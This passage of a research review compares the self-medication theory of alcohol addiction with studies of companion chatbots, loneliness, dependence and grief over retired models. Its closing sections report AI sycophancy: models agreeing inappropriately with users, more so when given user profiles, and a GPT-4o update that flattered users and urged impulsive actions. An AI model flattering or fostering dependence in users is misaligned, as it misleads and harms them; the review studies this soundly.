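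Khantzian's answer to the colleague who said that depression doesn't cause alcoholism would apply here too, because his claim was about suffering and these researchers counted disorders. A boy can be ashamed and lonely throughout his teens without meeting the criteria for any disorder. One finding in Schuckit's review fits Khantzian's view: children of alcoholics had more conduct problems, such as trouble with discipline at home and at school, which are closer to rage and poor self-regulation than depression is. But inherited impulsiveness could cause both the conduct problems and the drinking, even if drinking relieved nothing. Schuckit also accepted that a disorder comes first in a relatively small subgroup of alcoholics, and that some of the studies might have excluded the most disturbed people at the start.

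A later survey counts against the idea that drinking causes most of the distress. In *Prevalence and Co-Occurrence of Substance Use Disorders*, Grant, Stinson and colleagues used interviews with 43,093 Americans to separate mood and anxiety disorders induced by alcohol or drugs from those that arose independently. According to *In This Issue*, a journal's summary of the work, only a small fraction were drug-induced. But an "independent" depression need not have come before the drinking, because clinicians also use the word for one that starts afterward and persists through a long period of sobriety. The survey makes it harder to dismiss drinkers' depressions as after-effects of alcohol, but it doesn't show whether people drank because of them.

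Whether distress or drinking comes first may also depend on how serious the drinking is. *Longitudinal Interplay Between Alcohol Use, Mood, and Functioning in Bipolar Spectrum Disorders* found that more problematic drinking came before depression and mania in patients with bipolar disorder. Worse mood did not come before heavier drinking, which the paper called inconsistent with the self-medication hypothesis. *An exploration of the dynamic longitudinal relationship between mental health and alcohol*, which studied ordinary drinking and milder symptoms, contradicted a review concluding that heavier involvement with alcohol doubles the risk of depression. It suggests that something about problem drinking other than the amount of alcohol might bring on depression.

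### Drinking to improve one's mood

Crum and colleagues (2013) asked a narrower question that suits Khantzian's hypothesis better. Among people who already have mood symptoms, are those who drink to relieve them more likely to become dependent on alcohol? They used the same national survey as Grant's team, which re-interviewed participants about three years later. According to the Carlat Psychiatry Report's summary, *Self-Medication of Mood Symptoms with Alcohol is a Risk Factor* (2013), 4,221 of the 5,768 people with symptoms of depression or mania were not dependent on alcohol at the first interview. The interviewers asked participants whether they drank to improve their mood or calm down.

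By the second interview, 226 of the 4,221 had become dependent. Their odds of having reported self-medication were 4.8 times those of the people who had not become dependent, with a margin of error from 3.1 to 7.5. These figures imply that roughly one in five of the people who drank for their mood became dependent, compared with about one in twenty of the others.

This is the best evidence for Khantzian on timing, because people drank for relief before they became dependent. Its main weakness is that the researchers did not account for how much people drank. Those who drank to improve their mood may already have been drinking more, and heavy drinkers are more likely to become dependent whatever their reasons. The researchers also relied on a single, unvalidated question.

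All the people who became dependent had mood symptoms, so self-medication should have been most common among them, but only 15.4 percent had said they drank for their mood. Crum's team acknowledged that some may have been unwilling or unable to recognise why they drank. Among people who were already dependent and stayed so, the share was 48.5 percent. This fits Schuckit's view that dependence produces bad feelings which people then drink to relieve, but it also fits the idea that people who drink for relief find it hardest to stop.

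### Do people drink more on bad days?

If people drink to relieve distress, they should drink more on days when they feel worse. Dora, Piccirillo and colleagues tested this in *The daily association between affect and alcohol use* (2023) by pooling the original data from 69 studies. The 12,394 participants reported their moods and drinking once or several times a day, for a total of 353,762 days. The analysis compared each person's mood with their own average, so the result did not depend on whether unhappy people drink more than happy people in general.

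People were 5 to 10 percent less likely to drink on days when their negative mood was one standard deviation above their usual level, a difference the researchers considered too small to matter. On unusually good days, they were 16 to 28 percent more likely to drink. The results hardly changed when the researchers used only moods reported before the first drink, or when they looked at fear, hostility, guilt and sadness separately. Of the 38 co-authors who answered a survey before the analysis, 20 had expected people to drink more on bad days.

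The researchers also found that people who said they drank to cope drank more overall, but did not drink more on bad days. This is a problem for anyone who relies on patients' explanations, including Khantzian and Crum's team. People may remember the few evenings when they drank because they were miserable, and forget the many ordinary evenings when they also drank.

Dora's team gave several reasons for caution. Most people drink in the evening, at weekends and in company, so someone who feels low may stay at home and miss the occasion to drink. Very bad moods were also rare, with fewer than 1 percent of ratings above 70 out of 100. Only 790 participants came from studies of people seeking treatment for alcohol problems, the kind of people Khantzian's theory is about. The researchers still think it plausible that bad moods lead to drinking in people with severe alcohol problems. Their model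 put the effect of bad moods close to zero for more than 99 percent of participants, but such models pull each person's estimate towards the average, so they could miss a few people who do drink when upset.

In another analysis of diary studies, Tovmasyan and colleagues (2022) also found that good moods, and not bad ones, went with a greater likelihood of drinking. According to Dora's team, the same analysis concluded that people drank more on days when good or bad feelings were strong, so a bad mood might affect how much people drink rather than whether they drink. Dora's team found no such effect in their own larger dataset. Nervousness may be an exception. Maremmani, Maremmani and colleagues (2012), in *Clinical presentations of substance abuse in bipolar heroin addicts*, describe earlier research in which nervousness was the only bad mood that predicted more drinking later in the day,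 and people were less nervous when they had drunk.

Alcohol may still relieve distress. Dora and colleagues did not test how people felt after drinking, and they cite laboratory experiments in which alcohol improved people's mood and in which people drank more after researchers put them in a bad mood. Perhaps alcohol brings relief, but most people rarely drink for that reason in everyday life.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

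Researchers can test relief more easily with chatbots than with alcohol. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of experiments in which people rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale. In April 2023, the researchers assigned people to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another participant, on YouTube, or alone doing nothing. Some of those who thought they were talking to a human were talking to a chatbot. The effect sizes below express the change in loneliness relative to how much people's ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

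| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 0.15, in the wrong direction |

A chatbot helped about as much as a stranger did. The comparison with YouTube is less clear than it looks, because a significant drop in one small group and a non-significant drop in another do not show that the two drops differ. The researchers also excluded about half of the people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey, but they report that the results held when they included those people.

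A larger experiment with 1,381 people compared three chatbots built on the same language model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points among people who talked to a caring, friendly companion and by 2.1 points among those who talked to an assistant instructed to avoid emotional responses. It did not improve among those whose chatbot could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. The companion's advantage had an effect size of 0.38 over the assistant and 0.50 over the limited chatbot. People felt far more "heard" by the companion, and the researchers attributed most of its advantage to this. But few general-purpose assistants are as cold as the one in this experiment, so the gap between a companion and ChatGPT is probably smaller.

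People who rate their loneliness before and after talking to a friendly chatbot can guess what the researchers hope to find. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 713 people, in which they asked about loneliness only afterwards. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among people who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who had used the limited chatbot. People remembering and adjusting an earlier answer can't easily explain a gap that large.

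Some findings fit Khantzian's idea that people discover relief by accident. When the researchers asked 42 people in a preliminary study how they used technology to cope with loneliness, nobody mentioned an AI companion. In the 2023 experiment, people who talked to the chatbot felt less lonely afterward than they had predicted. By the following year, when many more people had used ChatGPT, predictions were more accurate.

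But the researchers paid ordinary people to talk to a chatbot at a set time, so the participants were not self-medicating, and most were only mildly lonely. The experiments show that a companion chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while, but not that lonely people seek one out or that it would do much for someone in despair.

### The next day

In 2024, De Freitas's team had people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes daily for a week and rate their loneliness before and after each session. A control group only rated their loneliness once a day. Across the week, the chatbot group's loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it, an effect size of 0.20. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same on each day after that.

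The ratings before each session show how much of the previous day's relief remained. People came to each session about as lonely as the control group, which had no chatbot and averaged roughly 36 over the week by the researchers' estimates. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in the chatbot group, but it fell in the control group too. De Freitas, in his later review, likewise describes the relief as acute and says it does not build up from one session to the next.

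Krystal thought alcoholics liked alcohol partly because it wears off. The chatbot's effect on loneliness also wore off in this study, but people were no lonelier the next day than the control group. A week may be too short for harm to appear, though, and 23 percent of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the control group. Some of those who left the chatbot group may have found the conversations annoying or upsetting.

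### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested both directions over a longer period. Hedrih (2026) describes the study in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. The 2,149 participants lived in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, and answered up to four surveys, four months apart. They reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, including conversation, company and advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26 and 30 percent had used chatbots in this way.

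In Folk and Dunn's surveys, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to report more social use of chatbots four months later, and people whose social use increased tended to feel more isolated in the following survey. These results suggest that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, but the second result depended on the measure of isolation. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling less connected.

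The evidence that loneliness comes before chatbot use is stronger than the evidence that chatbots deepen loneliness, because only the first result appeared with both measures. The broader measure may change too slowly to show harm within four months, or the result for isolation may be a chance finding. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys, which makes small changes harder to trust.

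A common cause could also produce the circle. Someone whose friends are gradually moving away might start talking to a chatbot in spring and feel more isolated by summer, even if the chatbot had no effect. Folk and Dunn found that sudden changes, such as a breakup or a move, did not lead to more chatbot use, but a check for sudden changes would miss a slowly fading friendship. Personality could also be a common cause. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Loneliness was instead associated with neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad), the size of people's social networks and problematic use.

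Assigning chatbot use at random would control for factors that cause both distress and chatbot use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial, but it had no group without a chatbot.

### Alcohol and chatbots on the same timescale

| | Alcohol | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Within the hour | Improves mood in laboratory experiments | Lowers loneliness by about 6 to 9 points out of 100 after a 15-minute conversation with a companion |
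| The next day | Heavy drinking can leave people nervous or low | Little sign of lasting relief or of harm |
| Over months or years | Drinking for relief comes before dependence; distress often follows heavy drinking and lifts when it stops | Loneliness comes before social use; more isolation follows on one measure but not on another |

The studies in the two columns measure different things. Most of the alcohol research is about depression, anxiety or general mood, while most of the chatbot research is about loneliness. A chatbot might relieve loneliness and do nothing for panic, or the reverse. As the long-term outcome, Crum's team predicted dependence, while Folk and Dunn predicted loneliness. The closest counterpart to Crum's study is a small one by Suh and colleagues, which compared people's motives for using AI with their problematic use a year later.

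The largest gap in the evidence is what people feel when they choose to open a chatbot. In De Freitas's experiments, the researchers decided when people would chat, and Folk and Dunn asked people to look back over four months. Neither method can show whether someone turns to a chatbot on bad days, which Dora's team could test for alcohol. It would be unwise to assume that they do, since most of the experts Dora's team polled assumed this about drinking and were wrong.

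The answer may be different for chatbots, though. Dora and colleagues note that bad moods come before smoking and binge eating, and suggest that this is because people can smoke or eat at almost any time, whereas they mostly drink at particular times and in company. People can also open a chatbot at almost any time, even at work without anyone noticing, so in that respect chatbots are more like cigarettes than alcohol. To test this, researchers would need people's mood ratings from throughout the day and the next morning, not only from when they opened a chatbot.

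Schuckit's method for telling whether drinking or depression came first would also work for chatbot use and loneliness. He advised doctors to wait about a month after a patient stopped drinking and see whether the depression lifted. If heavy users of companion chatbots felt less lonely after a month without them, the chatbots had probably been contributing to their loneliness. If they felt just as lonely, the loneliness probably had another source, and if they felt lonelier, the chatbots may have been helping.

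## How repeated relief becomes reliance

Most people who drink to get over a bad day never become alcoholics, so relief alone cannot explain addiction. Khantzian described addiction as "an attempt at self-correction that fails". The drug temporarily relieves what troubles people, but over time they come to take it for its own sake, and the original trouble remains.

The first step is learned through negative reinforcement. When an action removes something unpleasant, people become more likely to repeat it the next time they feel that way, which is how they learn to take aspirin for headaches. "Negative" refers to the removal, not to harm. The process favours whatever works fastest. A drink can ease dread within twenty minutes, and the hangover comes too late to undo the learning. Drinking therefore has an advantage over calling a friend, who may not pick up, even if talking to the friend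 would do more good by the end of the week.

The body also adapts to alcohol and opiates. The same amount has less effect (tolerance), and stopping brings on symptoms (withdrawal). A drinker who wakes up shaking feels better after a drink, and this relief strengthens the habit too. By the time the tradesman in Khantzian's 1981 chapter needed alcohol to start the day, relieving withdrawal was probably one of his reasons for drinking, whatever had first drawn him to the pub. People can therefore keep drinking after the original distress has gone.

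People who repeatedly rely on one source of relief get little practice at managing their feelings in other ways. Khantzian compared this to disuse atrophy, the wasting of a limb in a plaster cast. Someone who has drunk through every quarrel for ten years has had few chances to learn that anger passes. The comparison also offers some hope, because a cast is useful while the bone heals and exercise usually restores the muscle.

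Chatbot use involves no drug, so the chemical part of this account does not apply. The rest could apply, because talking to a companion chatbot does relieve loneliness for a while.

### Assigning people to use a chatbot

If brief relief were enough to create reliance, people who talk to a chatbot every day should start to rely on it. Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, ran the 28-day trial of daily ChatGPT use that supplied Shi and colleagues' data on changing preferences. Fang's team randomly assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

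People who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier and socialised less. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, meaning that they felt they needed it and were distressed without it, and reported more problematic use. These differences were small and remained after the researchers allowed for people's earlier scores. But people chose how long to chat beyond a daily minimum of five minutes, so someone whose month was going badly might have become lonelier and chatted more for that reason. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole group, but everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so these changes could have been due to the season.

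At the same amount of use, people assigned personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who could discuss anything, though also slightly lonelier. This doesn't fit a simple relief account, in which personal conversations should create the most dependence if they bring the most relief. The prompts may be partly responsible, since one was a request for help reflecting on what the person was most grateful for, which someone in distress would be unlikely to type. The adjustment for time also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because people with a free choice of topic chatted for about a minute longer each day.

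In an accompanying analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use, mainly of the voice version, by running automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveying more than 4,000 users. Very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. In the survey, however, the heaviest users differed only slightly from a random sample of voice users. They were a little more upset by changes to the chatbot's voice or personality and a little more likely to call it a friend, though most people in both groups did not. If reliance is concentrated in a few people, as Khantzian thought addiction was, an average across all users will mostly obscure it.

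Two smaller trials had better comparison groups. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), by Chandra and colleagues, reports the five-week experiment whose participants Suh's team later followed up. The 89 people assigned to daily emotional use became more attached to their chatbot, but neither they nor the 60 who used AI as usual became measurably more dependent.

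Guingrich and Graziano compared the companion chatbot Replika with three New York Times word games, including Wordle. Four weeks after the 21-day trial ended, 65 people in each group answered whether they had continued. Forty had kept playing the games after the trial, and 26 of them were still playing. Fourteen had kept using the chatbot, including six who still used it.

By this measure, the games were more habit-forming, which is good evidence that companion chatbots don't hook everyone who tries them. It is weaker evidence about people like Khantzian's patients, because the researchers did not select participants for loneliness, and someone who isn't lonely gets little relief from a companion. Most people who try addictive drugs don't become addicted either, so a group of 65 might contain few people at risk. Continued use is also different from dependence, since most people who play Wordle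 regularly don't depend on it.

### Wanting and liking

Long-term drug users often crave a drug they no longer enjoy much. Addiction researchers therefore separate liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but when they don't, a researcher who asks only about enjoyment might conclude that an addiction is fading when the craving is as strong as ever.

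The distinction between wanting and liking fits Khantzian's view that pleasure does not keep people addicted. It also gives a more exact meaning to his remark that the drug becomes an end in itself. But it threatens his theory too, because if wanting can grow without liking, it might also grow without any painful feeling to relieve.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for such a separation in chatbot users. They altered a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had their own experiences and showed an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked to for five to ten minutes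 every weekday for four weeks. The study was split evenly between emotional and political topics.

People's preference for the relationship-seeking versions faded, much as novelty does. In the first session, people rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because the relationship-seeking versions had lost some of their appeal and people had come to like the cold ones more.

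Several signs of wanting increased, however. People's sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions, although most of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. People who had used those versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later. People felt less understood by the AI over the same weeks, so a friendship deepening as the novelty wore off does not fully explain these changes.

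Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by how their own ratings changed.

| | Liked the AI more over time | Liked the AI less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it more | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Did not want it more | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The study describes the 23 percent who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. It is easy to read too much into that figure, because the four groups include everyone, and some people whose ratings hardly changed must have been placed in this one by chance. The comparison between versions is more informative, because chance should affect them all equally. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the dependency pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, there was about one extra person for every 11.

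Sadness at a goodbye is a weak measure of wanting. Craving makes people seek out the drug, and the trial didn't test whether people sought extra conversations. At the end, 44 percent chose to spend time saying goodbye to the AI, which suggests some attachment but could also be politeness. The separation between wanting and liking is probably real but small in ordinary people over four weeks.

### Tolerance

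A tolerant drinker gets less from each drink and drinks more to compensate. Chatbot users also seem to get less relief over time, but there is little evidence that they use chatbots more to make up for it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the improvement in mood after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot shrank slightly from session to session. In De Freitas's week-long experiment, the relief was greatest on the first day.

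But songs and jokes also wear off with repetition. People who get bored with something do less of it, whereas tolerance leads them to do more, and so far the evidence looks more like boredom. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study in which 118 people had seven short conversations with an older chatbot, Mitsuku, over three weeks. They came to like it less and told it less about themselves. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the average time people spent with ChatGPT hardly changed over the month. That is weak evidence against escalation, because the researchers had told everyone roughly how long to chat, and escalation is more likely to appear when people set their own limits.

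People in Kirk's trial found the most relationship-seeking version less appealing than a moderately warm one, and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues point out that this differs from drugs, where a larger dose generally means more dependence. However, time may be a better equivalent of dose than warmth, and they did not vary the length of the conversations.

### Withdrawal or grief

Heavy drinkers who suddenly stop can sweat, shake and, in severe cases, have seizures. People who give up a chatbot don't go through comparable chemical withdrawal, but they might still become restless, irritable or preoccupied, as gamblers do when they quit. The best evidence comes from cases where companies changed or removed a chatbot that users were attached to.

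After Replika removed a feature for erotic role-play, its users' Reddit posts became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health. According to De Freitas, OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 also caused a backlash, but with a weaker sense of loss. In both cases, people who had described the chatbot as someone they were attached to were more likely to show poor mental health and to long for the earlier version. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the "#Keep4o" campaign, in which users protested against the removal of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o. It cites earlier research in which people experienced changes to a companion as a bereavement. On the Reddit forum that *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyses, people mourned after model changes and shared ways to preserve a companion's personality. Some thought their companion had changed even when the model was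 the same.

The comparison with bereavement has some support beyond the language people use. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about. The only loss they expected to mourn more was that of a pet. De Freitas adds that they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion than by other losses. These were predictions, and people may be poor at predicting their own feelings.

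A substitute can end drug withdrawal but not grief. Methadone will stop a heroin user's withdrawal, and so will heroin from a different dealer. The #Keep4o campaigners still had ChatGPT, with a newer model that could talk about the same things at any hour, but it did not console them because they missed a particular model, much as a widow misses her husband.

Grief also depends on what people believe about the loss. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found the most intense grief among people who saw their companion as most human. Those who thought the change could be reversed got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. Those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more sense of closure, whereas people who choose to quit heroin still go through withdrawal.

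A third possibility is that the original distress has come back. A lonely man who loses his companion chatbot may just be lonely again, as he would be if his only friend moved abroad. To test this, researchers would need to know how he felt before he first used the chatbot, and then follow him for some weeks after he lost it. Drug withdrawal usually peaks and passes, but his loneliness would probably persist unless he found other company.

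People who post about losing a chatbot companion are likely to be those who took it hardest. Many others stop without any public sign of trouble. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and 108 of the 439 who answered both surveys had stopped using chatbots altogether. This doesn't show how hard they found it to stop, and nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not take the second survey. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that regular users typically cannot stop.

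### Skills that go unused

Disuse atrophy predicts that after months of relying on a chatbot, people should be worse than before at calming themselves, naming what they feel or asking someone for help, and that similar people who had not relied on one should show no such decline. None of the trials above reports a test of this. They mostly report how lonely people were and how much company they had, which are related to these skills but can change even if the skills do not.

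Even on those measures, the short trials found little. In Kirk's trial, relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on loneliness and social connection. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. After one and two weeks, their chatbot users reported wanting company and support more than the word-game players did, but the difference was gone by the third week. The chatbot may have increased their desire for company, or it may have failed to satisfy it.

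The longer-term signs are less reassuring. *Living with AI Companions* reports that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with people. Shi and colleagues found that people who shared more of their problems with ChatGPT during the 28-day trial were more likely to prefer AI for personal matters afterwards, and less likely to prefer a human, regardless of their initial preference. Someone who prefers a chatbot may still be able to talk to people, but might lose that ability after enough years of relying on one.

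The clearest example of skills fading comes from a year-long study of cancer specialists, which Suh and colleagues cite. Early improvements from using AI concealed the specialists' gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement. Coping with a lonely evening is a very different skill from reading a scan, but it also needs practice.

What the chatbot does for the person also matters. Khantzian told therapists to draw out and name feelings for patients who had no words for them, so he might have approved of a chatbot that suggests the word "humiliated." But he expected patients to learn to do this themselves, partly by listening to others tell their stories in group therapy. A fair test would be to take the chatbot away and check whether people name their feelings better or worse than they did before using one.

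### Reliance and overreliance

A person can rely on a chatbot without being harmed, just as people rely on a friend or an evening walk. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a taxonomy that tries to distinguish the two. They define emotional reliance as the extent to which people turn to an AI for emotional support and to manage their feelings. Under their definition, it becomes overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. They record harm separately so that researchers can test whether overreliance leads to it rather than assume so.

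Five researchers applied the scheme to 114 Character.AI and Replika conversation histories donated by 110 adults. They looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2 percent of the histories, but in only 9.8 percent of users' messages. Harm connected with the AI appeared in 10.5 percent of the histories. Five histories contained about 60 percent of the messages that showed overreliance, which again suggests that strong reliance is concentrated in a few people.

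The 63 percent figure probably overstates the problem. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, as when one user asked for a story about its "life as a spy". The most frequent was sharing one's private life. Neither behaviour is compulsive or exclusive, and people do both with friends they don't depend on. The behaviours closest to the definition were rare. Users said five times that they had no need to talk to others, and the researchers recorded compulsive return once.

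Conversation histories are poor evidence of compulsion, however, because someone who opens the app at three in the morning after resolving not to may type nothing about it. Nguyen and colleagues also excluded 41 histories that consisted only of role-play, reasonably, because a character's words may not reflect the user's feelings. But role-play was the most common type among the self-described addicts whose posts Shen and colleagues read. The distinction between behaviour and harm is also not entirely clear, since the list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", but it is still better than treating every sign of affection as harm.

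### The dispute over "addiction"

Researchers who measure problematic chatbot use have mostly borrowed their questions from addiction research. Suh and colleagues explain that psychiatrists' criteria for drug disorders became the model for scales of problematic gaming, internet and smartphone use. Yu and colleagues then adapted the same structure for their Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. Such scales typically cover preoccupation, tolerance, withdrawal, loss of control, neglect of other activities, trouble at work or school, and use to relieve a bad mood.

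The case for borrowing the criteria is that they describe recognisable trouble whatever its cause. Few people now doubt that some gamblers are addicted, even though gambling involves no drug. People with higher scores on Yu's scale also tended to be more depressed and distressed, so it seems to measure more than enthusiasm. Some chatbot users describe the whole pattern. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research that found conflict, withdrawal, tolerance and relapse, along with lost sleep and disrupted schoolwork.

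Critics object that the method can find addiction almost anywhere. It could count a keen violinist as addicted for thinking about the violin all day, practising for longer every year, neglecting other hobbies and playing to feel better. Before ChatGPT existed, Kardefelt-Winther warned against calling frequent use of a technology a problem when people can control it and their lives are going well. More recent critics say the same of ChatGPT and want clear evidence of lost control, distress, bad consequences and impaired functioning before anyone treats heavy use as a disorder. Some research on gaming supports them. Fang and colleagues cite a study in which intensely involved players fared better than lonely people who played more casually.

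The question about relieving a bad mood makes Khantzian's hypothesis harder to test. He proposed relief as the reason people become addicted, so if a scale also counts relief as a symptom, people who use chatbots for relief will score higher by definition. The link with depression does not confirm the hypothesis either, because depressed people may judge their own habits more harshly.

On present evidence, the critics are right to reserve "addiction" for people who have tried to cut down, failed, and suffered for it, and there is little sign that most heavy chatbot users are in that position. But their standard can delay treatment, because serious damage often comes late. Khantzian's tradesman seemed to manage his drinking for decades, and a doctor who waited for serious damage would not have treated him until his shop closed.

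Asking about failed attempts to stop would identify some people earlier, but researchers do not always include the question. Suh and colleagues dropped it from their version of Yu's scale, along with a question about feeling anxious or irritable without access, because both overlapped with another part of their survey. A person could therefore score high on problematic use in their one-year study without ever trying to use AI less.

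## What changes when the tool adapts to its user

Wine has the same chemistry whether the drinker is angry or lonely, so a drinker it doesn't help has to try other drugs to find one that does. Someone who gets an unhelpful reply from a chatbot can say so, and the next reply will be different. The user can therefore get a reply that suits them without switching chatbots.

In symbols, with f and g standing for "depends on":

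- Drug: relief = f(drug, state)
- Chatbot: relief = f(reply, state), where reply = g(state, history)

"State" means what the person is feeling. The chatbot can respond to this only as far as the person's words reveal it. "History" covers both what the person has already told the chatbot and the training in which other people's reactions shaped the model.

### A worked example

Suppose 300 people want relief, of whom 100 are angry, 100 feel depleted, and 100 feel cut off from other people. The table gives invented scores, out of 10, for how much relief they would get from three drugs and a chatbot.

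| Illustration (invented numbers) | Heroin | Cocaine | Alcohol | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Depleted | 3 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Cut off from others | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

Each drug also loses 2 points for its expense, danger and after-effects, while the chatbot loses none. Without the chatbot, the angry people choose heroin, the depleted people choose cocaine and the cut-off people choose alcohol, each for a net score of 5. Anyone who knew what a person felt could name their drug every time. With the chatbot available, all 300 people choose it because it scores 6 for everyone. Their feelings no longer predict what they use, so the data show no specificity, even though each person still wants relief from a particular feeling and gets it.

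The same chatbot can provide different remedies because its replies adapt to the user's feelings. Angry people get a chance to vent, depleted people get encouragement, and people who feel cut off get company. A researcher who recorded only which tool people used would miss these differences, which may be one reason studies of chatbot motives have found so little specificity.

This argument is convenient for Khantzian's supporters, so its limits should be clear. If the chatbot scored only 3 for anger, the angry people would go back to heroin and part of the pattern would return. A pill that scored 6 for every feeling would also remove specificity, even though it adapts to nobody. So if everyone chooses the chatbot, its replies may fit each person, or one kind of warm reply may suit nearly everyone. Researchers could test this by instructing a chatbot to answer angry people as though they were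 lonely. If relief depends on the fit, those people should feel less of it.

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants used a chatbot that had no access to their earlier conversations. They still rated its relationship-seeking versions 13 points more personalised, on a 100-point scale, than the cold ones, so people can mistake friendliness for personalisation.

### Within a conversation

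A language model takes the conversation so far as input each time it writes a reply, so anything a user reveals can change its later replies. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) add that users who dislike a chatbot's manner can give it new instructions or start a new conversation.

A model can adapt to a user by explaining something more simply, or by becoming sycophantic, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Agreement alone is not sycophancy, since users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging. They sent 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users. Some messages signalled that the user would welcome disagreement,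 and others that the user would not.

The models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 percent from users who seemed open to it. Human advisers may well do the same, but the study did not compare the models with humans.

Earlier conversation had a smaller effect. When the researchers put a long exchange about an invented user's life before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by about 2 percentage points, even if the exchange was about a different user. A long exchange about mathematics, science and coding lowered it slightly. Personal talk in general seems to make models a little more agreeable.

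### Memory

Many chatbots also store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without a profile drawn from each student's conversations. With the profile, overly agreeable advice increased by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, though Llama became more agreeable when given the full conversations instead.

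In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, a one-paragraph profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. All 14 models showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. This is the best evidence that models respond to the particular person, since a general tendency to agree would not depend on having the right profile. However, the test was artificial because the users were invented and the researchers wrote each message to encourage the model to agree with that user.

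More agreeable advice does not necessarily make people more attached. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations. Participants noticed the memory, and it made them see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend, but it had no effect on their emotional health or how much they liked the chatbot. A month may be too short for a shared past to matter. Namvarpour and colleagues found that memory helped shape the relationship in the teenagers' posts they analysed. They also cite earlier work in which users felt that forgotten details disrupted the relationship.

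### Training on approval

After a model's basic training, developers adjust it by rating its replies and making highly rated kinds of reply more likely. In this way a chatbot adapts to its users as a group. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong in an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model, released in late April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

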